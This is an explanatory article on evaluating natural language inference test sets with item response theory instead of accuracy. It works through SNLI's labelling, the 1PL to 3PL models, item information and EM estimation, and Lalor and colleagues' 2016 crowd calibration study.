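# Item response theory as an alternative to accuracy for natural language inference test sets

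## How natural language inference is tested and what accuracy leaves out

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one short text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Older papers call this recognizing textual entailment. Researchers have long used NLI to test how well a system understands the meaning of sentences, and they usually report accuracy, the share of sentence pairs the system labels correctly. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the test taker's ability and the properties of the question. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) proposed using IRT to improve on accuracy. They had about a thousand people answer each NLI question, used the answers to estimate how hard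 and how informative each question was, and scored systems relative to those people.

NLI tests later formed part of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks used to compare models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers of large language models rarely report NLI results.

### Three labels and five votes

The 2016 study drew its questions from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the corpus with 570,152 sentence pairs, at a time when the sets from the main entailment competitions held fewer than a thousand each. Four pairs from its development set serve as examples, each labelled E (entailment), C (contradiction) or N (neutral, meaning neither).

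| Premise | Hypothesis | Five votes | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | E E E E E | entailment |
| A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people. | A man is driving down a lonely road. | C C C C C | contradiction |
| An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. | N N E N N | neutral |
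| A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella. | A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella. | N N E C N | neutral |

The premises are nearly all captions of photographs. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw a caption without its photo and wrote a new one to fit each of three labels: definitely true of the scene, possibly true, and definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". About 2,500 people contributed. Because they wrote one sentence per label for each caption, the corpus has almost equal numbers of each label.

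Captions also made it easier to tell whether two sentences are about the same thing, a long-standing difficulty in judging contradiction. A sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both are about the same boat. Readers who know that two sentences describe one photo will usually assume they refer to the same thing. The race car pair above depends on that assumption.

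The label one worker intended is weak evidence of the correct answer, so Bowman and colleagues sent about 10% of the corpus, 56,951 pairs, to four more annotators each. With the writer's own label, each pair had five votes, and any label with at least three became the gold label, the one that counts as correct. After catching some early workers guessing at random, the team restricted the job to about 30 people it trusted. Some 98% of the pairs received a gold label. The vote was unanimous for 58.3% of pairs, and one or two annotators dissented on roughly 40%. The gold label differed from the writer's label in 6.8% of cases. Every pair in the development and test sets went through this check. The later MultiNLI corpus, which *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced, also used five labels per pair and the three-vote rule.

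The gold label keeps no trace of the split behind it. The fairy costume pair scraped through with three votes, the soccer pair had all five, and from then on they count the same. (Whether a pair with such a split has a single right answer at all is a separate problem.)

### Accuracy as an unweighted mean

In the vocabulary of testing, each pair with its gold label is an item, and whoever answers it, person or system, is a respondent. Let x_ij be 1 if respondent j gives item i its gold label and 0 if not. On a test of N items,

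accuracy_j = (x_1j + x_2j + … + x_Nj) / N

Accuracy gives every item the same weight, 1/N. SNLI's test set has 10,000 pairs, a few of which are excluded because they have no gold label, so each pair counts for about a hundredth of a percentage point, however easy or hard it is. Lalor and colleagues make the same criticism of precision, recall and F1, the other usual measures.

A small invented example shows what the equal weights conceal. Three systems answer six items, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

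| Item | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 33% |

Items 1 and 6 don't affect the comparison. Without them, A and B still tie and C still trails by one item; only C's accuracy changes, from 33% to 25%. In general, the gap in accuracy between two systems is the number of items only the first got right minus the number only the second got right, all divided by N. Items that both got right or both got wrong cancel out. For A and B, the gap is (2 − 2)/6 = 0, even though they disagree on four of the six items.

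Items that models all get wrong or all get right can't distinguish between them, and real examples of both kinds are easy to find. Bowman and colleagues describe a premise in which a German shepherd bites a man in padded arm protection, with the hypothesis "A man bit a dog". All the models they examined wrongly called it entailment. The Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* lists published test accuracies from 50.4% to 93.1%, with the runner-up at 92.3%. The top two systems fail on 6.9% and 7.7% of the items, so they can disagree on at most 14.6%. Both get at least 85% of the test set right, and those items don't help tell them apart.

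The same list has many ties. Four different designs share an accuracy of 86.3%, the smallest with 380,000 parameters (not counting its word representations) and the largest with 4.7 million. Nobody can tell from accuracy alone whether they get the same pairs wrong. They may well fail on different pairs, because SNLI mixes several kinds of inference. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, went through 100 random test pairs by hand and found that 47 required everyday knowledge of the world, such as how to make a snow angel. In 28, a word in the premise entailed or contradicted a word in the hypothesis. A system with a good vocabulary and little knowledge of the world could therefore get the same accuracy as one with a poor vocabulary and more knowledge of the world.

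### What classical test theory adds

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by a constant, and psychologists have a long-established theory of such totals, classical test theory. It starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E

The true score is the average that a respondent would reach over many independent repetitions of the test, and the error is whatever pushes a single result above or below it. From this follows the notion of reliability, which de la Torre, Sijtsma and Kreitchmann (2026) set out in *Revisiting reliability and measurement precision*: the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. The typical size of the error is then the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). If scores on a 90-item test have a standard deviation of 10 items and a reliability of 0.84, the error is typically 10 × √0.16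 = 4 items, and a lead of two items means little. (The repetitions take some imagination in the case of a computer system that always answers the same pair the same way. Any error would have to come from the choice of pairs.)

That is already more than accuracy alone offers, but it concerns the test as a whole. Classical test theory can also describe individual items, although Lalor and colleagues dismiss it, saying it "cannot provide information for individual items". Practitioners routinely compute two statistics for each item. The first is the proportion of respondents who get it right, which measures its difficulty. The second is the correlation between success on the item and the score on the rest of the test, which shows how well the item separates strong respondents from weak ones. A negative correlation is usually reason to throw the item out, and *autopsych*, an article on a software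 tool for analysing tests, gives 0.10 as a level below which one may flag an item as weak.

The main problem with both statistics is that they depend on the group that took the test, according to a University of Miami comparison of the two theories. If a stronger group is given the same sentence pair, the proportion of right answers rises and the item looks easier, even though it hasn't changed. Respondents and items are also measured on different scales, respondents by their number of right answers and items by the proportion of people who get them right. If someone scored 70 out of 90, and 60% of the group got a certain item right, there is still no formula for that person's chance of getting that item right. IRT provides one by placing the respondent's ability and the item's difficulty on the same scale.

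Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), however, defend the plain total in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*. They point out that in the simplest IRT model, where items differ only in difficulty, the number of right answers contains all the information in the data about ability, so it makes no difference which items a respondent got right. In that model, systems A and B above would have the same estimated ability, and accuracy would leave out no information about it. Even in many richer models, respondents with higher totals have higher ability on average, provided that all the items measure one thing and that a more able respondent is never less likely to get an item right.

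Accuracy is often a sound way to rank systems tested on the same items. Item response theory can give two systems with equal scores different ability estimates only if some items separate strong from weak respondents more sharply than others do, and only data can show whether NLI items differ in this way. Whether or not they do, an accuracy of 88% doesn't indicate whether the test was easy or how people would have done on it.

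### Where the 2016 proposal came from

Lalor and colleagues borrowed their alternative to accuracy from educational testing, where IRT is an established way to build and score exams such as the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) and the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE). Exam questions vary widely in quality, and examiners want scores to be comparable even when candidates answer different questions. Researchers comparing NLI systems face much the same problem.

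Within language processing, the methods closest to item response theory were statistical models of annotators, most of which derive from a model developed for medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer errs in compiling patients' records when nobody knows the true answer. For each annotator and each true label, the model has a probability of the annotator giving each possible label. An algorithm estimates these probabilities and the true labels together.

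*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a case with two labels, where label 1 is correct for 20% of items and label 2 for 80%. Two annotators answer 1 and a third answers 2. The first two correctly label 75% and 65% of the items that are really 1s, but they also give label 1 to 40% and 30% of the items that are really 2s. The third correctly labels 90% of the 1s and 80% of the 2s. The weight for label 1 is then 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and for label 2 it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Dividing each by their sum gives label 1 a probability of 0.11, so the majority was very probably wrong.

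*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) used a simpler model designed to account for careless crowd workers. In this model, an annotator either gives the true label for an item or "spams", picking a label out of habit without regard to the sentence. On 800 textual entailment items labeled by 164 annotators, the model recovered 93% of the expert labels, compared with 90% for majority voting. Its estimates of each annotator's trustworthiness correlated at up to 0.91 with the annotators' actual accuracy.

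In both models, an item influences an annotator's answer only through its correct label. For example, a given annotator has the same chance of correctly labeling either of the two neutral pairs in the first table, the smiling men and the fairy costume, even though voters disagreed on the second. Hovy and colleagues deliberately left out difficulty because it would have added many parameters, and an earlier model that included it reached the same 93% on the entailment data.

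Not every earlier model had this limitation. In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) gave each image in a labelling task its own difficulty and described the result as a version of IRT for cases where the right answers are unknown. In a simulation with 1,000 images, half of them hard, their method got 4.5% of the labels wrong, against 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's and 11.2% for majority voting. Lalor and colleagues believed they were the first to bring IRT to language processing. That claim seems overstated, because Hovy and colleagues had already called their own method an item-response model and compared it, on entailment data, with one that included difficulty.

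Lalor and colleagues' new purpose was to measure the respondent's ability, taking the gold label as given. Annotation models instead treat the correct label as unknown and the annotators' errors as noise. Lalor and colleagues used people's responses to set the ability scale, then placed a computer system on it as one more test-taker.

They wanted to find out which sentence pairs belong in a test of a particular ability, and drop the rest. They also wanted to use the remaining pairs as a standalone test for scoring any later person or system. They hoped that such a test could be short, which would free more of a dataset for training. SNLI's five votes per pair were too few for either aim. If 60% of people would label a pair correctly, a sample of five estimates that share with a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 points for a sample of a thousand.

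## The item response model and its parameters

With a thousand answers to a sentence pair, researchers can see both the share of people who got it right and how that share differs between weak and strong respondents. Item response theory describes this difference with an item characteristic curve, which gives the probability of a right answer at every level of ability. Researchers can't observe ability directly, so the model assigns each respondent a number, θ (theta). The scale is usually set so that 0 is the average of the group whose answers were used to fit the model and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Nearly everyone falls between −3 and 3.

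### From one parameter to three

The simplest model has a single parameter per item, its difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here p is the probability of a right answer and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. p depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, p = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of getting it right. In *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, Baker (2001) works through an item with b = 1, for which the chance of success is 0.12 at θ = −1, 0.27 at θ = 0, 0.50 at θ = 1 and 0.88 at θ = 3. A harder item has the same S-shaped curve, shifted to the right.

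This is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also known as the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) is θ − b, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every item.

The two-parameter model (2PL) lets items differ in discrimination, a:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

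The curve still passes through 0.5 at θ = b, and its slope there is a/4. Take two easy sentence pairs that both have b = −1. For the first, a = 2, and the chance of success rises from 0.12 at θ = −2 to 0.88 at θ = 0. For the second, a = 0.8, and it rises only from 0.31 to 0.69. Baker describes a discrimination of 0.8 as moderate and anything above 1.7 as very high. (Much of the literature reports discrimination on another scale, where the same item has a value 1.7 times smaller, so published figures aren't always comparable.)

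The two curves cross at θ = −1. Respondents below that ability do better on the flat pair and those above it do better on the sharp pair, even though both pairs have the same difficulty. In the 1PL model, curves never cross, so the order of the items from easy to hard is the same for everyone.

Discrimination can also be negative, in which case the curve falls and more able respondents are less likely to answer correctly. Baker treats this as a warning that the item is badly written or that some misinformation is common among able respondents. In NLI, a wrong gold label could have the same effect, because people who read the pair correctly would be marked wrong.

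In both models, the chance of success falls towards zero for very weak respondents. That is implausible for NLI, where somebody who picks one of the three labels at random is right a third of the time. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor, the guessing parameter c:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

We can interpret the formula as describing a respondent who works out the answer with the 2PL probability, L, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability c. The total chance of success is L + (1 − L)c, which equals c + (1 − c)L.

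The floor changes the meaning of difficulty. At θ = b, the chance of success is c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2, halfway between the floor and certainty. If c is 1/3, that is 2/3 instead of 1/2. The slope at that point also shrinks, to a(1 − c)/4. With c = 1/3, the chance of success on the sharp pair would rise from 0.41 at θ = −2 to 0.92 at θ = 0, a gain of 51 percentage points, compared with 76 without guessing.

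The value of c comes from the data and needn't be 1/3, because people who can't work out the answer seldom choose evenly among the labels. On the "A man bit a dog" pair, for example, the shared words may lead weak respondents to choose entailment, so c could be close to zero. Baker notes that practitioners don't accept values above 0.35, which is barely more than the 1/3 expected from blind guessing among three labels.

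Each extra parameter requires more data. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, puts the minimum that most experts would accept at 150 responses per item for the 1PL model and 250 for the 2PL, with more again for the 3PL, and adds that the 3PL usually gives results much like those of the 2PL. Lalor and colleagues, with nearly a thousand responses per pair, had enough to start from the 3PL. (A rarer four-parameter model also lowers the ceiling, for items that even the best respondents sometimes miss.)

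The curves also relate ability to accuracy. The number of right answers expected from a respondent with ability θ is the sum of their chances of success on all the items. In a four-item example from Baker, the chances at θ = 1 are 0.73, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.62, so the expected score is 2.61 out of 4, an accuracy of 65%. The same respondent would have a different expected accuracy on four other items, but θ would still be 1.

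### How much one answer narrows the estimate

Item information measures how useful an answer is for estimating a respondent's ability. For example, a strong respondent's correct answer to an easy pair adds little to the estimate. Item information has a short derivation for the 2PL model.

Let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the answer that actually occurred, is

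x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to θ shows in which direction, and how strongly, the answer pushes the ability estimate. In the 2PL model, p itself changes with θ at the rate a·p(1 − p), so the slope is

a·p(1 − p) × [x/p − (1 − x)/(1 − p)] = a(x − p)

A right answer therefore pushes the estimate up by a(1 − p) and a wrong one pushes it down by a·p. When p is close to 1, a right answer hardly moves the estimate. A wrong one moves it a lot but almost never happens. Information is the average of the squared slope. Because x has mean p and variance p(1 − p), that average is

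I(θ) = a²p(1 − p)

The two easy pairs, both with b = −1 and c = 0, give these values:

| Ability θ | Chance of success, a = 2 | Chance of success, a = 0.8 | Information, a = 2 | Information, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

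An item's information is highest where ability equals difficulty, and there the sharp pair provides more than six times as much as the flat one. At θ = 1.5, the sharp pair's information has dropped to about 0.03, because a respondent that strong gets it right 99% of the time. The flat pair provides more information at that level, though neither provides much. High discrimination concentrates an item's information in a narrow range of ability, so the item helps to compare strong NLI systems only if that range is near their own level.

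Guessing reduces information further, mainly for weak respondents, whose right answers may be luck. For the 3PL model the formula becomes

I(θ) = a² × (1 − p)/p × ((p − c)/(1 − c))²

Raising the guessing parameter c from 0 to 1/3 reduces the information from the highly discriminating sentence pair from 1.00 to 0.50 at ability θ = −1, and from 0.42 to 0.08 at θ = −2.

If answers to different items are independent once ability is fixed, their log-likelihoods add up, and so does their information. The standard error of the ability estimate is then approximately

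SE(θ) = 1 / √(I₁(θ) + I₂(θ) + … + I_N(θ))

Ten copies of the sharp pair have a total information of 10 at θ = −1, which gives a standard error of 0.32. At θ = 1.5 the total is only 0.27 and the standard error is 1.9, nearly twice the standard deviation of ability in the crowd. Replacing five copies with equally sharp pairs of difficulty 1.5 gives a standard error of 0.44 at both ability levels.

The number of pairs a test needs depends heavily on how close their difficulty is to the respondent's ability. A standard error of 0.3 requires a total information of 1/0.3², or about 11. For a respondent at θ = 1.5, twelve sharp pairs of difficulty 1.5 would be enough, but it would take about 420 sharp pairs of difficulty −1. A short test can therefore measure well, as Lalor and colleagues hoped, and a long test full of easy pairs can measure strong systems badly. Classical test theory's usual standard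 error would miss this difference because it is a single figure for the whole test.

The formula is an approximation that works best for long tests. It also treats the item parameters as exact, although they are estimates with their own errors.

### What the model assumes

Lalor and colleagues state four assumptions: respondents differ along one dimension of ability, the chance of a correct answer follows the item's curve, a respondent's answers are independent of each other once ability is accounted for, and different respondents answer independently. NLI data could violate any of these.

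Livingston calls the single ability the main assumption of the theory. If it holds, θ contains everything about a respondent that could help predict an answer. But a respondent with a large vocabulary and one with more everyday knowledge could have the same θ, and the second would still do better on a pair about snow angels. Livingston points out that many real tests break the assumption, such as a history test with questions on government, technology and the arts, but that the method can still work if the test is close enough to one-dimensional. Whether an NLI test set is close enough has to be checked in the data. Models with several abilities also exist, but they require more parameters.

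Local independence means that answers are independent given ability. It fails most obviously when two pairs share a premise, as many in SNLI do. For example, two pairs built on the caption about the black race car might each have a 0.8 chance of success for respondents of a certain ability. Under local independence, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of these respondents would get both right. But if a tenth of them misread the caption and miss both pairs, while the rest have a 0.89 chance on each, then each pair still has a success rate of 0.8 but 71% of the respondents get both right. Because the second answer partly repeats the first, adding up the information from both makes the standard error too small. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, lists other kinds of shared context with the same effect, including a shared reading passage or prompt template. Two pairs with the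 same caption should be rare in a random sample of 90 from tens of thousands, but they are common in a full test set.

According to Livingston, an item's position in a test and the items just before it can make the item easier or harder, and users of the model have to assume that these effects are small. For example, someone who labels 90 sentence pairs in a row may well be less careful by the end.

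Respondents aren't independent if two crowd workers compare answers or one person uses two accounts. A thousand response patterns would then contain less information than a thousand independent ones, and the item parameter estimates would seem more precise than they are.

The last assumption is that the curve rises with ability and has the logistic shape. One of the 2016 pairs has the premise "A person is shoveling snow" and the hypothesis "It rained today", and its gold label is contradiction. A hasty reader might choose contradiction, while a more careful one might reason that it can rain and snow on the same day and answer neutral. If enough of the best readers did so, the curve would level off or fall at high ability. Lalor and colleagues kept this pair after checking its fit, so any such effect was apparently weak among their respondents. The exact shape matters less than the rise. Some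 models use the cumulative normal curve, which looks almost the same, and others allow any curve that never falls.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

The answers alone can't determine where zero lies on the ability scale or how large a unit is. Suppose someone multiplies every ability and difficulty by 15 and adds 100, as in IQ scores, and divides every discrimination by 15. A respondent at θ = 0 moves to 100. The sharp pair moves from b = −1 to b = 85, and its discrimination drops from 2 to 0.133. The product a(θ − b) is 2 × 1 = 2 before the change and 0.133 × 15 = 2 after it, so the chance of success stays at 0.88. The same holds for every respondent and item, so both scales fit any set of answers equally well.

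Researchers set the scale of ability by convention. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual convention, which gives ability a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population that the respondents represent. In the 1PL model, fixing every discrimination at 1 already sets the unit, so researchers only need to choose the zero point.

On this scale, an ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the calibration crowd, the people whose answers were used to estimate the item parameters. The scale measures ability only relative to that crowd. Because 0 is the crowd's average and not an absence of ability, a respondent at 2 isn't twice as able as one at 1. If the researchers had recruited a crowd with the same spread but an average half a standard deviation higher, the respondent at 1.2 would be at 0.7.

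Researchers disagree about how much the unit means. In the 1PL model, a one-unit gap between two respondents is the same gap in log odds on every item. In the 2PL model, the gap in log odds equals the item's discrimination, so it is 2 on the sharp pair and 0.8 on the flat one. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that equal units follow from the structure of the data only in the Rasch model, while in the 2PL they come from assuming a logistic curve and a normal distribution of ability. Supporters of the Rasch model therefore prefer to drop items that don't share a common slope. Their opponents reply that this discards real information about which items separate respondents well. The dispute matters little for ranking NLI systems, but it is a reason for caution about statements such as "system A leads B by twice as much as B leads C".

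### Whether the parameters depend on the sample

Textbooks often say that item parameters, unlike the proportion of right answers, don't depend on the group that took the test. Baker illustrates this with two groups who answer the same item, one with abilities from −3 to −1 and the other from +1 to +3. The weak group's results trace the lower part of the item's curve and the strong group's trace the upper part. Since both are parts of the same curve, fitting the model to either group's results gives b = −0.39 and a = 1.27.

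The demonstration treats the abilities as known and places both groups on the same scale. In practice, someone who calibrated the groups separately would set each group's average ability to zero. The same item would then have a difficulty of 1.61 in the weak group, whose average on the shared scale is −2, and −2.39 in the strong group, whose average is +2, even if both analyses used the same unit. Both values describe the same curve, and they differ by 4 because the group averages do. To put two calibrations on one scale, researchers need a link between them, such as items that both groups answered.

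Estimates from two samples also won't match exactly. Baker says they should be "in the same ballpark", and how close they come depends on the size of the samples, how well the curve fits, and which part of the curve the respondents cover. For example, people with abilities between 1 and 3 all have at least a 98% chance of getting the sharp pair from the earlier table right. A researcher with only their answers would have almost no way to estimate the pair's difficulty or slope.

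The more serious condition is that the item must work the same way in both groups. One pair in the 2016 study has soccer players grabbing each other as they go for the ball, with the hypothesis "A group of football players are playing a game". The gold label is contradiction, which makes sense to an American, but a British reader would call soccer players football players and conclude that the hypothesis follows from the premise. The pair would therefore have a different curve in each country, and people of equal ability would have different chances of giving the gold label, a problem known as differential item functioning. Lalor and colleagues recruited only in the United States, and they dropped this pair. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* lists this invariance among the model's assumptions, which seems right, since the fitting procedure does not guarantee it.

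An item's curve can also change over time. Livingston notes that scores from a stored set of items are correct only if people still respond to those items as they did at calibration, and calls this "a big 'if'". An exam question becomes easier once it leaks, and a published sentence pair can likewise become easier for a system that has seen it in training.

### Estimating the parameters

The respondents' abilities and the item parameters are both unknown at the start, though either could be estimated if the other were known. If the abilities were known, for example, one could find an item's curve simply by grouping people by ability, plotting the share of each group that got the item right, and adjusting a and b until the curve fit the points.

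Abilities and item parameters can be estimated together by choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. With 1,000 people and 90 items, the 2PL model would have 1,000 abilities and 180 item parameters. As Chen and colleagues explain, however, every new respondent adds another unknown ability. If the number of items stays the same, the item estimates don't converge on the true values, however many people take part. They converge only if the number of items grows too.

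Marginal maximum likelihood, the method in the 2016 study, avoids this by treating the respondents as a random sample from a population. It averages over the abilities a person might have, weighting each by how common it is. The likelihood of the data is

L = Π_j ∫ [ Π_i p_i(θ)^x_ij × (1 − p_i(θ))^(1 − x_ij) ] f(θ) dθ

The part in square brackets is the probability of respondent j's whole response pattern at ability θ, where x_ij is 1 if respondent j got item i right and 0 if not. The function f is the distribution of ability, typically normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The integral averages over θ, which removes the individual abilities and leaves only the item parameters to estimate. The outer product multiplies the results for all respondents.

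Maximizing this directly is difficult because the parameters of all items are tied together inside the integral. Bock and Aitkin (1981), in *Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Item Parameters*, made it practical with an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating where the respondents lie and refitting the items. Woodruff and Hanson (1996), in *Estimation of Item Response Models Using the EM Algorithm for Finite Mixtures*, set out the steps for a grid of possible abilities:

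1. Choose a grid of ability values and give each one a weight, its share of the population. About 20 values is the minimum for reasonable results with the 2PL and 3PL models. Give every item starting parameters, such as a = 1 and b = 0.
2. For each respondent and each grid value, multiply the probability of the response pattern by the weight of that value. Divide by the sum over the grid, so that each respondent's shares add up to 1. This is Bayes' theorem.
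3. Add up these shares over all respondents. The result is the expected number of people at each grid value and, for each item, the expected number of them who got it right. Steps 2 and 3 form the expectation step.
4. For each item separately, find the parameters whose curve best fits these expected counts. This is the maximization step, and it is the same curve fitting as if abilities were known.
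5. Return to step 2 with the new parameters, and stop when they hardly change.

A small example illustrates step 2. The grid has three abilities, −2, 0 and 2, with weights 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, which give a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The test consists of the two easy pairs, whose current parameters are a = 2 and a = 0.8, with b = −1 for both. Two people each get one pair right.

| | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
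|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp pair right, flat pair wrong: probability of the pattern | 0.082 | 0.273 | 0.083 |
| Multiplied by the weight | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.010 |
| Share of the respondent | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Sharp pair wrong, flat pair right: probability of the pattern | 0.273 | 0.082 | 0.002 |
| Multiplied by the weight | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.0003 |
| Share of the respondent | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.003 |

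The algorithm splits each person across the grid of ability values instead of assigning them a single one. In step 3, these two respondents together count as 0.40 of a person at θ = −2, and 0.05 of that comes from the respondent who got the sharp pair right. With a thousand respondents, such fractions add up to usable counts at every grid value.

Both people have an accuracy of 50%, but the one who missed the pair with higher discrimination is much more likely to be at the bottom of the scale. If both pairs had the same discrimination, the two rows of shares would be identical.

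Woodruff and Hanson show that once the shares are fixed, the best parameters for one item don't depend on those of the others, so a computer can carry out step 4 by solving 90 small problems instead of one large one. They also describe an optional addition that replaces the assumed weights with the shares found in the data. The distribution of ability then needn't be normal, but the results need rescaling to restore the chosen mean and variance.

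According to *The IRT Procedure*, the documentation for the statistics package SAS, the EM algorithm is the most widely used method for these models but lacks a reliable test of when to stop. The parameters may change very little from one round to the next while still far from their best values, which can seriously bias the estimates. SAS therefore uses a different optimizer by default. The grid also grows quickly with the number of abilities, since 20 values for each of three abilities make 8,000 combinations. EM can easily handle a single ability and 90 items, but for the much larger datasets common in language processing, *Item Response Theory for Natural Language Processing* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) recommends faster, approximate variational methods.

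## From a thousand annotators per pair to a small test set

Calibration takes so many answers per sentence pair that it would be very expensive for a full test set of 10,000 pairs. Lalor and colleagues therefore started with a sample of 180 SNLI pairs and kept 124 after removing those that looked unsuitable or didn't fit the model.

### Choosing the pairs

They drew only on pairs that already had five votes, and formed two sets. In 4GS, the gold label had four of the five votes, and in 5GS it had all five. They randomly picked 30 entailment, 30 neutral and 30 contradiction pairs for each set. The pair about the two smiling men from the first section, with one dissenting vote, was eligible for 4GS. The pair about the woman in the fairy costume had only three votes for neutral, so it was excluded from both sets, along with the other most disputed pairs in SNLI.

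Lalor and colleagues assumed that 4GS would be harder because someone had already disagreed with each label. They chose 90 pairs per set because a worker could complete that many while still paying attention. To check the sample, they ran a neural network that Bowman and colleagues had published with the corpus. It was about as accurate on the 180 pairs as on the SNLI test set, so the sample was not unusually easy or hard, at least for that system.

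Requiring five annotators to agree is a fairly loose filter. If 80% of people would choose a certain label for a pair, five of them will all choose it 33% of the time (0.8⁵). 5GS therefore probably contained some pairs that would divide a large crowd.

### Collecting and grading the answers

For each set, Lalor and colleagues recruited 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw all 90 pairs one at a time and chose one of the three labels for each, which took about half an hour in total. The labels were mixed so that nobody could get through the task by repeating one answer. Workers had to be in the United States, as a rough guarantee that they spoke English, and have an approval rating above 97% on earlier jobs. The task also included questions that anyone paying attention would get right. Discarding the workers who failed these left 976 complete response patterns for 4GS and 983 for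 5GS.

That comes to about 176,000 usable answers for 180 pairs. Bowman and colleagues had collected about 228,000 extra votes to check nearly 57,000.

Bowman and colleagues had found that even a very strict approval threshold let random guessers through, and had relied on a few trusted workers instead. That solution doesn't work for calibration, which needs weak respondents as well as strong ones. Thirty excellent readers would show only the top end of each item's curve. But in an open crowd, carelessness can be mistaken for low ability. Someone who reads well but clicks at random through a third of the pairs ends up with much the same total as someone who reads attentively but badly. The attention checks removed only 2.4% of the workers from 4GS and 1.7% from 5GS, and some careless ones probably got through.

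The researchers then scored each answer 1 if it matched SNLI's gold label and 0 otherwise. They kept this label, which came from five people's votes, even for pairs where most of the nearly one thousand new annotators disagreed with it.

### How far the crowd agreed

More than half of the workers chose the same label for 173 of the 180 pairs (96.1%), but only 129 pairs (71.7%) had a two-thirds majority. Such majorities were more common in 5GS, at 82.2% of pairs, than in 4GS, at 61.1%.

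Lalor and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement among many annotators. For one sentence pair, take every possible couple of annotators and count the share of couples who chose the same label. If 80% of a large crowd choose entailment, 15% neutral and 5% contradiction, that share is 0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665. Averaging over all sentence pairs gives the observed agreement, P. Some of it would occur by chance, and if the three labels are equally common overall, the chance agreement P_e is 1/3. Kappa is the part of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved:

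κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for labels chosen at random. For a balanced set in which every vote splits 80/15/5, κ = (0.665 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.50. Kappa for a single label is calculated with the other two labels merged into one category.

| Fleiss' kappa | Overall | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4GS | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
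| 5GS | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| All SNLI pairs with five votes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

If the labels are equally common, the overall figures mean that two randomly chosen annotators would agree on about 62% of the pairs in 4GS, 73% in 5GS and 80% in the original check.

Lalor and colleagues point out that agreement is much lower with more annotators, especially in 4GS. The number of annotators is unlikely to be the reason, since kappa is an average over couples of annotators and its expected value hardly depends on how many couples there are. The last row also covers a different mixture of sentence pairs, most of them unanimous. A fairer comparison for 4GS uses its own original votes. When four people agree and one dissents, 6 of the 10 possible couples agree, so κ is about (0.6 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.40. The new crowd's κ is 0.43, so agreement on 4GS did not fall.

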